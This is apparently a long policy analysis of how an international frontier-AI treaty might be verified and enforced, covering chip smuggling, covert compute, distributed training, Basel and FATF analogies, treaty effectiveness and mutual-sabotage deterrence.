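C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted chips were still being smuggled into China through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, the US Commerce Department had said by December that it would require licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for companies headquartered in the US.

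Restricted buyers can rent chips over the internet more easily than they can smuggle them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls renting the "path of least resistance" for these buyers. The rented chips could be in a declared data centre, so inspectors would also need to know who was renting them.

### Leaks that chip counting cannot close

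A registry has to exempt small groups of chips, or it would cover many universities. The MIRI draft lets an owner leave up to 16 H100s undeclared. If 200 owners with 16 each could train one model together over the internet, their 3,200 chips could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in 90 days.

Developers have begun to do this on a smaller scale. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally, so slow connections matter less. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. That took 6 × 10²² FLOP by the 6ND rule. The company reported that its chips were computing 83% of the time, so distance left them idle for about a sixth of the time. In March 2026 the Covenant-72B project reported training a model with 72 billion parameters on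 about 1.1 trillion tokens over the internet, which took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. This was about half the MIRI draft's limit, a twentieth of the EU's threshold and an eightieth of the computing used to train Llama 3.1.

Splitting a project over many sites also gives other states more chances to find one. A 10²⁷ run would need 32 sites of 10,000 H100s. If each had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one came to light would be

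1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81

Distributed training threatens a low compute threshold more than a high one. Scher and Thiergart conclude that a regime may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, because cheating states are likely to spread the work out.

Registries also cannot cover open-weight models that developers have already released, so governments can realistically control only future releases. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so they lag the best closed models by roughly the six or seven months that ChinaTalk estimates for Chinese developers. A treaty that froze development tomorrow would leave everyone with models about as capable as the best of mid-2026. Their owners could also train them further. Sixteen H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit on further training, 10²³ FLOP, in about six months, and no inspector would notice if the owner exceeded it.

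A state that stole a trained model could skip training and would need a large computing site only to run many copies. Chip counting cannot prevent the theft, so any treaty would also have to cover the developer's own security. Insiders are a particular danger. After its contractor Edward Snowden leaked secret files in 2013, the US National Security Agency monitored all staff for unusual behaviour and required two people to approve risky tasks, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* AI companies could copy these measures, but constant surveillance might discourage the whistleblowers on whom inspectors rely.

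### How much a state could hide

The most detailed public estimate of a covert project comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, according to Timewell. In this scenario, the United States and China regulate AI together and keep developing it under shared limits. A passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% (an 80% interval) of the AI computing that exists worldwide when the deal begins, without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts a competent effort a year before the deal begins and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the scenario's co-authors puts the median at roughly 0.5% and thinks the figure for an American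 project would be similar.

For the 20.2 million chips in existing counts, the interval is about 20,000 to 280,000 chips, with a median of about 100,000. If each ran at the speed of an H100, 100,000 chips could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in just over nine months.

The upper end of the range may be too low. Epoch's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3% of the same total, more than twice the top of the range. The figures are not directly comparable, because Chinese companies use much of the smuggled hardware in data centres they could declare, and the plan's controls would be tighter than today's. But smugglers have already defeated controls that the United States took seriously, and the range depends heavily on the assumption of competent enforcement. The AI Futures Project says its own team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially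 uncertain.

The danger of a hidden project depends on what everyone else is doing. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The co-author estimates a chance of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, and about 50% that the deal breaks down or badly degrades within ten years.

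These are personal judgements about a plan that lets its members keep advancing. Under the MIRI draft, members would stop at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a project with 100,000 hidden chips could pass that limit in about seven hours. A stricter treaty makes each hidden chip more valuable, although the draft's research ban would deny a cheater new methods to copy. The openness preferred in Plan A would make such methods available. The co-author estimates that a covert project could use 38% of all progress if developers published their training code, compared with 7% if auditors worked in isolation.

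The diversion estimate does not indicate how soon other states would discover the project. Suppose that they have a 5% chance of finding it each month. The chance that it is still secret after t months is

0.95ᵗ

If a state had a 5% chance of being discovered each month, a 90-day training run would finish undiscovered 86% of the time. If the state first spent 18 months buying chips and building the site, at the same monthly risk, the chance of finishing in secret would drop to 34%. The 5% is only an illustration, and the real risk would be higher for a 450 MW site than for a few containers. For a large project, most of the chance to catch the state comes before it switches the chips on, so intelligence agencies would have to be watching chip sales and construction before a treaty takes effect.

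## Standards without a treaty: what financial regulation shows

Inspectors and chip registries can do little until governments accept them, which would probably take a treaty. Financial regulators have spread common rules across most of the world without one. Officials agree on a standard with no legal force, each country writes it into its own law, and other countries review the result. In some cases, banks and investors then avoid the countries that fall short. A few countries could start an AI regime the same way, but the financial version has been slow and has worked least well on the most powerful states.

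### How bank rules spread

The Basel Committee consists of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Rich countries set it up in 1974, after the collapse of the German bank Herstatt caused losses abroad. Under its charter, it has no supranational authority. It decides by consensus and expects its members to adopt its standards fully and on time.

Its main standard concerns capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything. The 1988 version required

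capital ≥ 8% × (the sum of each asset × its risk weight)

Suppose a bank had $1 billion each in business loans, mortgages and American government bonds, with risk weights of 100%, 50% and 0%. It needed capital of at least 8% of the weighted total of $1.5 billion, or $120 million.

The international standard for bank capital began with two countries that had large markets. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a capital standard of their own, which foreign banks might have had to meet in New York and London. By December, Japan and the other members of the Basel Committee had accepted a common proposal. Many countries outside the committee later adopted the standard too.

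Since 2012 Basel Committee members have also reviewed one another's rules. Some complained that the reviews were too mechanical, according to ORF America's *Basel Committee at 50*. Reviewers also found ambiguities in the standards themselves. In 2014 they rated the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The EU kept several of the disputed provisions and faced no penalty.

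The standards did not prevent the 2008 financial crisis. A 2004 revision had let large banks estimate risk weights with their own models. In the summer of 2007 the British regulator approved the models of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, which then announced that it had surplus capital and raised its dividend by 30%. Seven weeks later, depositors were queuing to take their money out. The bank had relied on short-term borrowing that it could no longer get, and no Basel standard limited such reliance. An AI standard could fail in similar ways if developers assessed their own models, or if the standard was based on training compute while the danger came from how companies used their AI agents.

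The committee completed its response to the crisis in December 2017, and later postponed the start from 2022 to 2023. By October 2025 the final standards were in effect in just over 40% of member jurisdictions, according to Suit Up Desk, an unofficial tracker. American regulators proposed a version in 2023 that would have raised capital requirements significantly. It failed because Congress, the banks and governors of the Federal Reserve opposed it, as Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026) explains. A second version, proposed in March 2026, would instead cut the largest banks' core capital requirements by up to 4.8%, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. Regulators were still taking comments on it in June, more than eight years after the committee agreed on the standard.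 Britain had meanwhile delayed its own rules until 2027, partly to see what the Americans would do.

### Grey lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts more pressure on countries than the Basel Committee does. The G7 created the FATF to combat money laundering, and it later took on terrorist financing. Experts from other governments evaluate each country against 40 recommendations. They look at both laws and results, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers.

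The FATF updates two lists three times a year. Countries on the grey list have promised to fix serious weaknesses. Those on the blacklist, such as Iran and North Korea, do not cooperate, and the FATF asks other governments to apply extra checks or countermeasures to them.

Grey-listing imposes no formal restrictions. But if Jamaica is listed, a bank in Frankfurt that handles payments for a Jamaican bank may check them more closely, and it may close the account if the checks cost more than the business is worth. Investors may also treat the list as a warning.

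*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates how much grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows. Its main estimate covers 81 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, including 28 that the FATF had grey-listed. A listed country may lose investment for other reasons, such as a recession or higher American interest rates. Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 variables that might capture those reasons, too many for an ordinary regression, so they used lasso, a machine learning method that discards variables that add little to a prediction. They used it to select the variables that predicted capital inflows and, separately, those that predicted grey-listing, then controlled for both sets when estimating the effect of listing.

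Inflows were lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP around the time of listing, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 10.5%. A country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, or $25 billion a quarter, would lose about $1.9 billion of inflows in each quarter affected. The estimate covers the three quarters before and after the announcement. With only one quarter on either side, it falls to 4.8%.

In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a smaller drop of 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for the same country. They tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from what banks had already done during the evaluation, which may explain part of the difference. Their estimate is probably the better guide to what a list adds once investors know about a country's problems. They also found that inflows recovered only 40–70% of the loss after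 a country left the list. Because some of the loss persists, countries have a good reason to avoid being listed but less reason to hurry to get off the list once they are on it.

### When a powerful state refuses

A listing does the most harm to countries that depend on foreign banks. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the drop was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Kida and Paetzold excluded China and most rich countries, so their estimate is weak evidence about the states that matter most for frontier AI.

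The FATF has never grey-listed the United States. In 2016 its evaluators found that the country failed the recommendation on identifying the real owners of companies. Congress passed a law to fix this in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. Failing that one recommendation was not enough to meet the FATF's criteria for listing, and the organisation has listed members as large as Turkey and South Africa, so the lack of a US listing does not prove favouritism. But a listing would probably affect the United States less than other countries, since few international banks could do without dollars.

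The global minimum tax is a clearer case of a powerful state getting its way. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed through the OECD that large multinationals should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country. If a company paid less somewhere, other countries could collect the difference. A company that made $1 billion in a tax haven and paid 5% there would owe another $100 million. A government that refused to join would therefore give up revenue without protecting its companies.

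Trump declared on his first day back in office, in January 2025, that the deal had no force in the United States, where Congress had never enacted it. Congress then considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that collected the difference from American companies. In June the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups from the main collection rules, and Congress dropped the retaliatory tax. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026.

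Dozens of countries still apply the tax, and a low-tax country can still raise its own rate on American companies to 15%, so the former OECD official's claim in IPS Journal that the effort "unravelled" is a little too strong. But the rule for dealing with holdouts failed against the largest one, the United States. If an AI regime relied on trade penalties, the United States could again threaten penalties of its own.

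### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) adapted the financial model and similar arrangements in aviation and shipping to propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries. A country would qualify if its laws met an international minimum and its regulator could enforce them. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

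The United States already treats foreign airlines this way. If the Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's regulator does not meet international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

Trager and colleagues suggest that countries could license companies that train large models, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and the training and release of models above a compute threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP. National regulators would oversee the companies, and the IAIO would assess only the regulators. This avoids much of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because no foreign inspector would need to see a developer's code. The IAIO would still need some technical knowledge to write good standards, and countries with frontier developers might not share it.

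Punishing a violator usually hurts the country that does it, so each government would rather leave it to the others. Making enforcement a condition of certification could counter this, because a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that such a strict agreement would be harder to start, and that others might follow if a major market left.

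To be certified, the United Arab Emirates, for example, which plans one of the largest AI data centre sites outside the United States, would first pass a licensing law and appoint a regulator. If it lacked experts, it could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf, but it would have to impose any penalties itself. The IAIO would then assess whether the law worked, perhaps by checking that data centres had reported their chips and turned away unlicensed customers. Once certified, the Emirates could buy chips from members and sell AI services to them. In return, it might have to stop importing AI products from uncertified countries, possibly including China.

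Suppose a data centre in Abu Dhabi let a foreign developer train a model using 10²⁵ FLOP without a licence. The UAE could keep its certificate if its regulator punished the operator. If the regulator ignored the case, the IAIO could withdraw the certificate, and other members' laws would then block chip shipments and AI sales until the regulator acted.

The Emirates has already faced this kind of pressure in financial regulation. The FATF published a critical evaluation in 2020, grey-listed the country in March 2022 and took it off the list in February 2024. Foreign direct investment rose from about $21 billion in 2021 to about $31 billion in 2023, although it might have risen more without the listing. Losing access to chips would probably be a stronger threat than grey-listing, because so few companies make them. But a process that takes almost four years would be too slow for AI, since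 a developer could train several generations of models in that time. The IAIO would need the power to suspend a certificate within weeks.

The import ban would be hard to apply. A customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part, and anyone can download an open-weight model without it going through customs. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

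The proposal also assumes that countries have competent AI regulators. The IPS Journal article argues that the Basel Committee works because its members send officials with roughly the same responsibilities. Only a few countries have an AI ministry, and none of those ministries can investigate or punish companies. Government institutes that test models could become the equivalent of bank supervisors, but most cannot order a company to do anything.

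Trager and colleagues cite the FATF's own figures as evidence that such regimes work. By its count, the share of countries that comply with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But they note that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. An AI body could have the same problem if countries passed the required laws but nobody could tell whether models had become safer.

### Market pressure today

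The EU already uses access to its market to influence foreign developers. Those covered by the AI Act must generally appoint a representative in the EU. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that sets out one way to comply. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to the company.

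Trager and colleagues point to the EU's privacy law, which led companies such as Apple and Google to change their policies and influenced regulation in at least 120 countries. The AI Act may spread less evenly. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so safety measures built into training will probably apply everywhere. A company can more easily limit reports or release conditions to Europe, or withhold a product there. In 2024, Meta did not license companies based in the EU to use its new Llama models that process images.

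A company that cares only about profit will obey a rule to keep a market if

cost of obeying < profit from that market

If a developer makes a profit of $10 billion a year, a fifth of it in Europe, it will accept costs of up to $2 billion a year to stay there. If countries that supply half its profit impose the same rule together, the limit rises to $5 billion. Small countries have little influence alone. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants the right to cut off a model to be a "condition of the sale", allAfrica reports, but a developer could easily give up sales in Barbados.

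Macron's proposal to make market access depend on the Paris Call's principles could create a larger bloc, but the proposal would first need a measurable standard, which the declaration lacks. France also could not easily shut out a model that complies with the AI Act, because the Act sets common rules for the whole EU market. The EU would have to change those rules.

The country that supplies the models has leverage too, because a government that threatens to exclude American models must be prepared to do without them. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic took them offline to comply, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026). Macron called the decision "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI.

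Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord does not depend on market access. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Basel standards have no legal force either, but the officials who set them can write binding rules for banks, whereas the companies that signed the accord promised to control themselves. The accord's main potential advantage is that an auditor inside a company could see its unreleased models. Outsiders would benefit much more if the auditors had to publish their findings or report them to a regulator.

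### What market access cannot reach

| Activity | What an importing country can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a model online | Fine the developer, or forbid businesses to use the model | The developer may leave the market |
| Releasing an open-weight model | Forbid businesses to use it | People can still download copies |
| Using a model inside the company | Require audits of the company before it may sell anything | The internal model may be worth more than the market |
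| Military use | Very little | The customer is usually the developer's own government |

Sales are the easiest of these to control because a foreign government can identify the seller and the customers. A model that a company uses only for its own research has no foreign customers. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. However, Commission guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run, so a developer that plans to sell in Europe may have to assess risks before release. The Act gives regulators much less control over a model that the developer never offers there.

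Governments could set conditions for the whole company, such as requiring any developer that sells a chatbot to let auditors examine its unreleased models as well. But if the developer in the example expected an internal model to bring it $10 billion by speeding up its research, it would rather lose its $2 billion of European profit than give up that model. Strict rules on sales alone might even encourage companies to keep their most capable models to themselves.

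Market access has still less influence over military AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exemptions like the AI Act's recur across the countries it examines, and that governments often do not publish their military rules. Trager and colleagues left military AI out of their proposed regime because they expected progress there to be slow, and hoped that civilian rules would serve as a test. But they define civilian AI as everything not built under the state's direct authority for sensitive purposes, so a government could remove a project from the regime by putting its defence ministry in charge.

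The United States and China also have little AI trade with each other to lose. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, and China blocks ChatGPT. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Other countries can use their markets to influence what American and Chinese companies sell abroad, but they probably cannot make either government give up a project it considers vital to its security.

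## Enforcing the rule against a state that breaks it

Market pressure probably won't stop a determined government from breaking the rule, so a treaty needs other ways to make cheating unattractive. No world police force could impose them.

### When cheating pays

Suppose that cheating brings a state a gain of G if nobody notices, and costs it L if others catch it in time to take the gain away. If they detect cheating with probability p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. A state that weighs only these payoffs will comply when

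p ≥ G / (G + L)

If a state gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 5 when caught, other states have to detect cheating at least 67% of the time to deter it. If they raise the penalty to 40, detecting it 20% of the time is enough.

AI complicates this in two ways. The others may detect the project only after the state has trained its model and copied it. Let s be the chance that, once they detect the project, they stop it before it pays off. If they fail, the state pays L but keeps G, and the condition becomes

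p ≥ G / (sG + L)

If s is 0, a penalty of 40 works only if the others catch the state at least 25% of the time. A penalty of 5 never works, because the state gains 10 and loses only 5 even if they catch it every time.

A government might also believe, rightly or wrongly, that advanced AI would give it a decisive advantage over its rivals, which would make G enormous. With G = 1,000, a penalty of 40 deters the government only if the chance of detection is about 96%or higher, even if the others always stop the project in time once they detect it. If they stop it only 90% of the time, no detection rate is high enough, because even a state that was certain to be caught would keep 1,000 a tenth of the time, an average of 100, and lose only 40 to the penalty. Against such a government, stopping the project matters far more than punishing it afterwards.

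### Whether treaties achieve their aims

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined decades of quantitative research on treaties. Hoffman wrote in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders, that the team searched 11 databases and found 224 relevant studies among 24,096 records. His co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus that about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine and that the analysis covered 53 treaties. To compare effects on subjects as different as tariffs and child labour, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its uncertainty.

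Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. In those five fields, the only design feature associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, meaning a specific penalty that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This fits the compliance condition, because better detection achieves little if nobody stops or punishes the violator.

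Trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism. Reciprocity probably explains part of this. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) exchange concessions. Each member therefore has something to withdraw if another breaks its promise. Human rights treaties lack this kind of reciprocity, because a government cannot usefully respond to another's violation by mistreating its own citizens.

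Smaller negotiating groups also seemed to produce better treaties, perhaps because large groups dilute the text to reach consensus. The treaties' effects were largest around signing, much smaller after ratification and absent after entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that negotiations may change governments' behaviour more than the legal duty does. If so, talks between the United States and China might be useful even if the Senate never approved a treaty.

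The review is weaker evidence about AI than its title suggests. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to follow, in which case the penalties would not be the cause of their compliance. A Z-statistic also rises with the size of a study, so it does not reliably distinguish a large effect from a small one measured precisely. The averages can hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may work but lack rigorous studies. The finding on enforcement is a good reason to include penalties in an AI treaty, but it does not show how large they must be to deter a state that expects to dominate the others.

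### From a public finding to force

| Response | Who decides | Who can block it | Main weakness against an AI violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public finding | The treaty's board or council | A majority, or any member if the body needs consensus | Embarrassment costs a powerful state little |
| Suspension of benefits | Member states or a compliance committee | Usually a large minority of members | States with frontier developers need few benefits |
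| Denial of chips and services | Governments of supplier countries | Any major supplier that keeps selling | Chips already delivered still work |
| Economic sanctions | The Security Council, or governments acting on their own | A permanent member, but only in the Council | Large economies can retaliate |
| Withdrawal by other parties | Each party for itself | Nobody | It frees the violator too |
| Sabotage and force | The Security Council, or states acting on their own | A permanent member, but only in the Council | It could start a war |

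Publicly finding that a state has broken the rule takes few resources and sometimes works, as it did when emissions of a banned CFC were traced to eastern China. But the factories responsible had no strategic value to Beijing, unlike a frontier AI laboratory. The lists published by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) hurt states more because banks and investors react to them.

Suspending a state's treaty benefits works best when the state wants them back. In April 2008 the Kyoto Protocol's compliance committee barred Greece from trading emission credits because of flaws in its reporting system. Greece fixed the flaws and regained access that November. In April 2021 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights, but Syria still had not fully accounted for its weapons when rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The convention also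 lets members recommend collective measures and refer grave cases to the Security Council. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Sometimes Supports International Treaty Enforcement* cites Syria as evidence that such provisions can be "too weak to count".

Denying chips to a state that broke an AI rule would hurt it more, but slowly. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a joint embargo on technology with military uses. A Japanese and a Norwegian company broke it in the early 1980s by selling the Soviet Union machine tools and controls that helped its navy make quieter submarine propellers. An embargo also leaves the violator with the chips it already has. If suppliers cut China off completely, it could still finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 26 days with the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI has traced there, assuming that it pooled them and each was as fast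 as an H100. The United States would be even harder to cut off because Taiwan, which makes most of its advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which supplies the machines for making them, both depend on American military protection.

Economic sanctions have a mixed record. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues counted 34% of 204 cases as at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape examined 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. Sanctions helped to bring Iran to a nuclear deal in 2015, but North Korea has enlarged its arsenal under UN sanctions since 2006. A large economy can also retaliate. When China restricted exports of rare earth metals in 2025, carmakers ran short of them. In the truce that followed, the United States suspended a new export control for a year.

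The other parties can also stop complying. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach of a two-party treaty allows the other side to suspend or end it. In a larger treaty, a party may suspend its own duties if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret superintelligence project surely would. Parties can do this without a vote, but they give up the protection the treaty was meant to provide.

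Force has sometimes stopped a weapons programme. Israel bombed Syria's secret reactor in September 2007, and Syria did not rebuild it. But after Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq greatly expanded its secret nuclear work. International law permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Training a model would probably not count as the armed attack that justifies self-defence.

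### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists expect governments to use sabotage whether or not a treaty exists. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

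"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state that builds superintelligence will either control it and be able to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would rather disable the project than accept either outcome. If every government understands this, none has much reason to start. The paper argues that this deterrence already exists between the AI powers, and that treaties without a threat of force will fail.

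The sabotage would begin with spying. Hackers or recruited insiders could then secretly degrade a training run, and open cyberattacks could disable a data centre's cooling or power. If these attacks failed, a state might fire missiles at the data centre or threaten targets unrelated to AI. To prevent misunderstandings, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain these steps in advance, accept inspections and build data centres far from cities. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as a 1972 treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles to keep both superpowers vulnerable.

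In the compliance condition, sabotage raises s, the chance of stopping a project in time. This is its main attraction, because s matters most when the expected gain is enormous.

Critics doubt that governments could agree on when to attack. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear strike is a clear trigger, but AI development has no comparable moment. Hendrycks has suggested using fully automated AI research as the trigger, meaning thousands of AI systems designing their successors without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this leaves almost no margin for error. Automation also grows gradually, so a state could advance in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. The essay also finds the argument circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make states accept inspections, but without inspections a government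 cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections have automated research taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that vague threats can deter. Their example is that American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without giving an exact threshold, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The example is only partly convincing, because a blackout is obvious, whereas a foreign government may not know that a company has automated its research.

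Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. MIRI notes that developers can restore the last undamaged copy of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state could also bury its data centres or spread training over many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. This is a good answer for today's largest sites but does not help with hidden ones, and the AI Futures Project's median estimate is that China could hide about 100,000 chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's projects and be able to sabotage them. *Against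 racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if the projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

The danger of war is the most serious objection. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, argue that a state that abandons its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed. Threatening to destroy the project therefore gives the state little reason to stop. L in the compliance condition is then close to zero, so a state will break the rule unless detection is almost certain. Rivals could raise L by threatening targets other than AI, but doing so could lead to war between nuclear powers.

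Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race for superintelligence creates this danger, and that agreed steps would make an attack less likely to cause panic. They add that sabotage can be useful even if it does not stop a rival, because it can slow the rival's project and steer it away from the riskiest methods. They are right that governments might attack each other's data centres without anyone recommending it. But preparing such attacks and leaving data centres exposed could make attacks more likely.

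Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that these dynamics would slow AI development by at least six months. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out effective sabotage, and if it did so, a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are personal guesses, and he notes that China's decision would depend partly on how it expected the United States to react.

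Other RAND strategists advise nearly the opposite. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance, as well as resilience, instead of threats of preventive war.

MIRI would keep the threats but tie them to something easier to see, such as the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This seems the most useful change, because both sides could use a treaty's chip counts and declarations to tell when a state had crossed the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections and jointly controlled off-switches will supplement spying and sabotage. Sabotage is therefore more plausible as a backup to a treaty than as a substitute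 for one.

### When the violator has a veto

The United States and China are the states most able to break a frontier AI treaty, and each can veto Security Council measures against itself. If other states respond to only half of the violations they detect, they must detect 40% of violations instead of 20% for a penalty of 40 to deter a violation that gains 10.

An international court would not solve the enforcement problem. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a UN Security Council resolution that called on it to comply.

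Trade law has done better because the countries harmed by a violation can retaliate themselves. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the WTO ruled against the tariffs the following year. The EU then threatened tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs. But the United States later blocked the appointment of new appeals judges, and the WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

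Drafters can weaken the veto by making penalties automatic. When the Security Council endorsed the 2015 Iran deal, it agreed that UN sanctions would return 30 days after a participant complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore help restore the sanctions but not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to suspend chip sales, but the United States and China would first have to agree that it could be used against them, and either could still ignore the result.

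Other governments can also punish a permanent member without the Council. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries and Japan froze about $300 billion of its reserves. Russia continued the war, and its economy shrank by a little over 1% that year and grew the next. Sanctioning the United States or China would cost other countries more, because their economies are much larger than Russia's.

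### Arms control without an enforcer

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons although neither would accept a higher authority. Each complied largely because the other could build more weapons if it broke the limits.

The two-state game from earlier shows how this can work if the states play it every year. Each gets 3 a year while both restrain themselves. A cheater gets 4 until the other side notices and starts racing, and 1 a year from then on. Suppose that each state values next year's payoff at a fraction d of this year's, and that the other side takes m years to notice. Leaving aside any shared disaster, honesty pays if

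dᵐ ≥ 1/3

At d = 0.9, this holds for delays of up to ten years, assuming that the cheating state does not win the race before the other side can respond.

That assumption largely held for nuclear weapons. Each superpower had thousands of warheads, so a few dozen hidden ones would not have let it win a war. Satellites could count missile silos, and from 1972 a joint commission discussed complaints in private. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors watched the superpowers destroy 2,692 missiles. New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, led to more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications.

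This system corrected at least one serious violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the Soviet Union fixed the problem. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The refusal worked because the Soviet Union wanted the new treaty, although Soviet politics had also changed under Gorbachev.

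Several of these treaties later ended. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice, because it wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. It left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had many such missiles. Russia suspended New START in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

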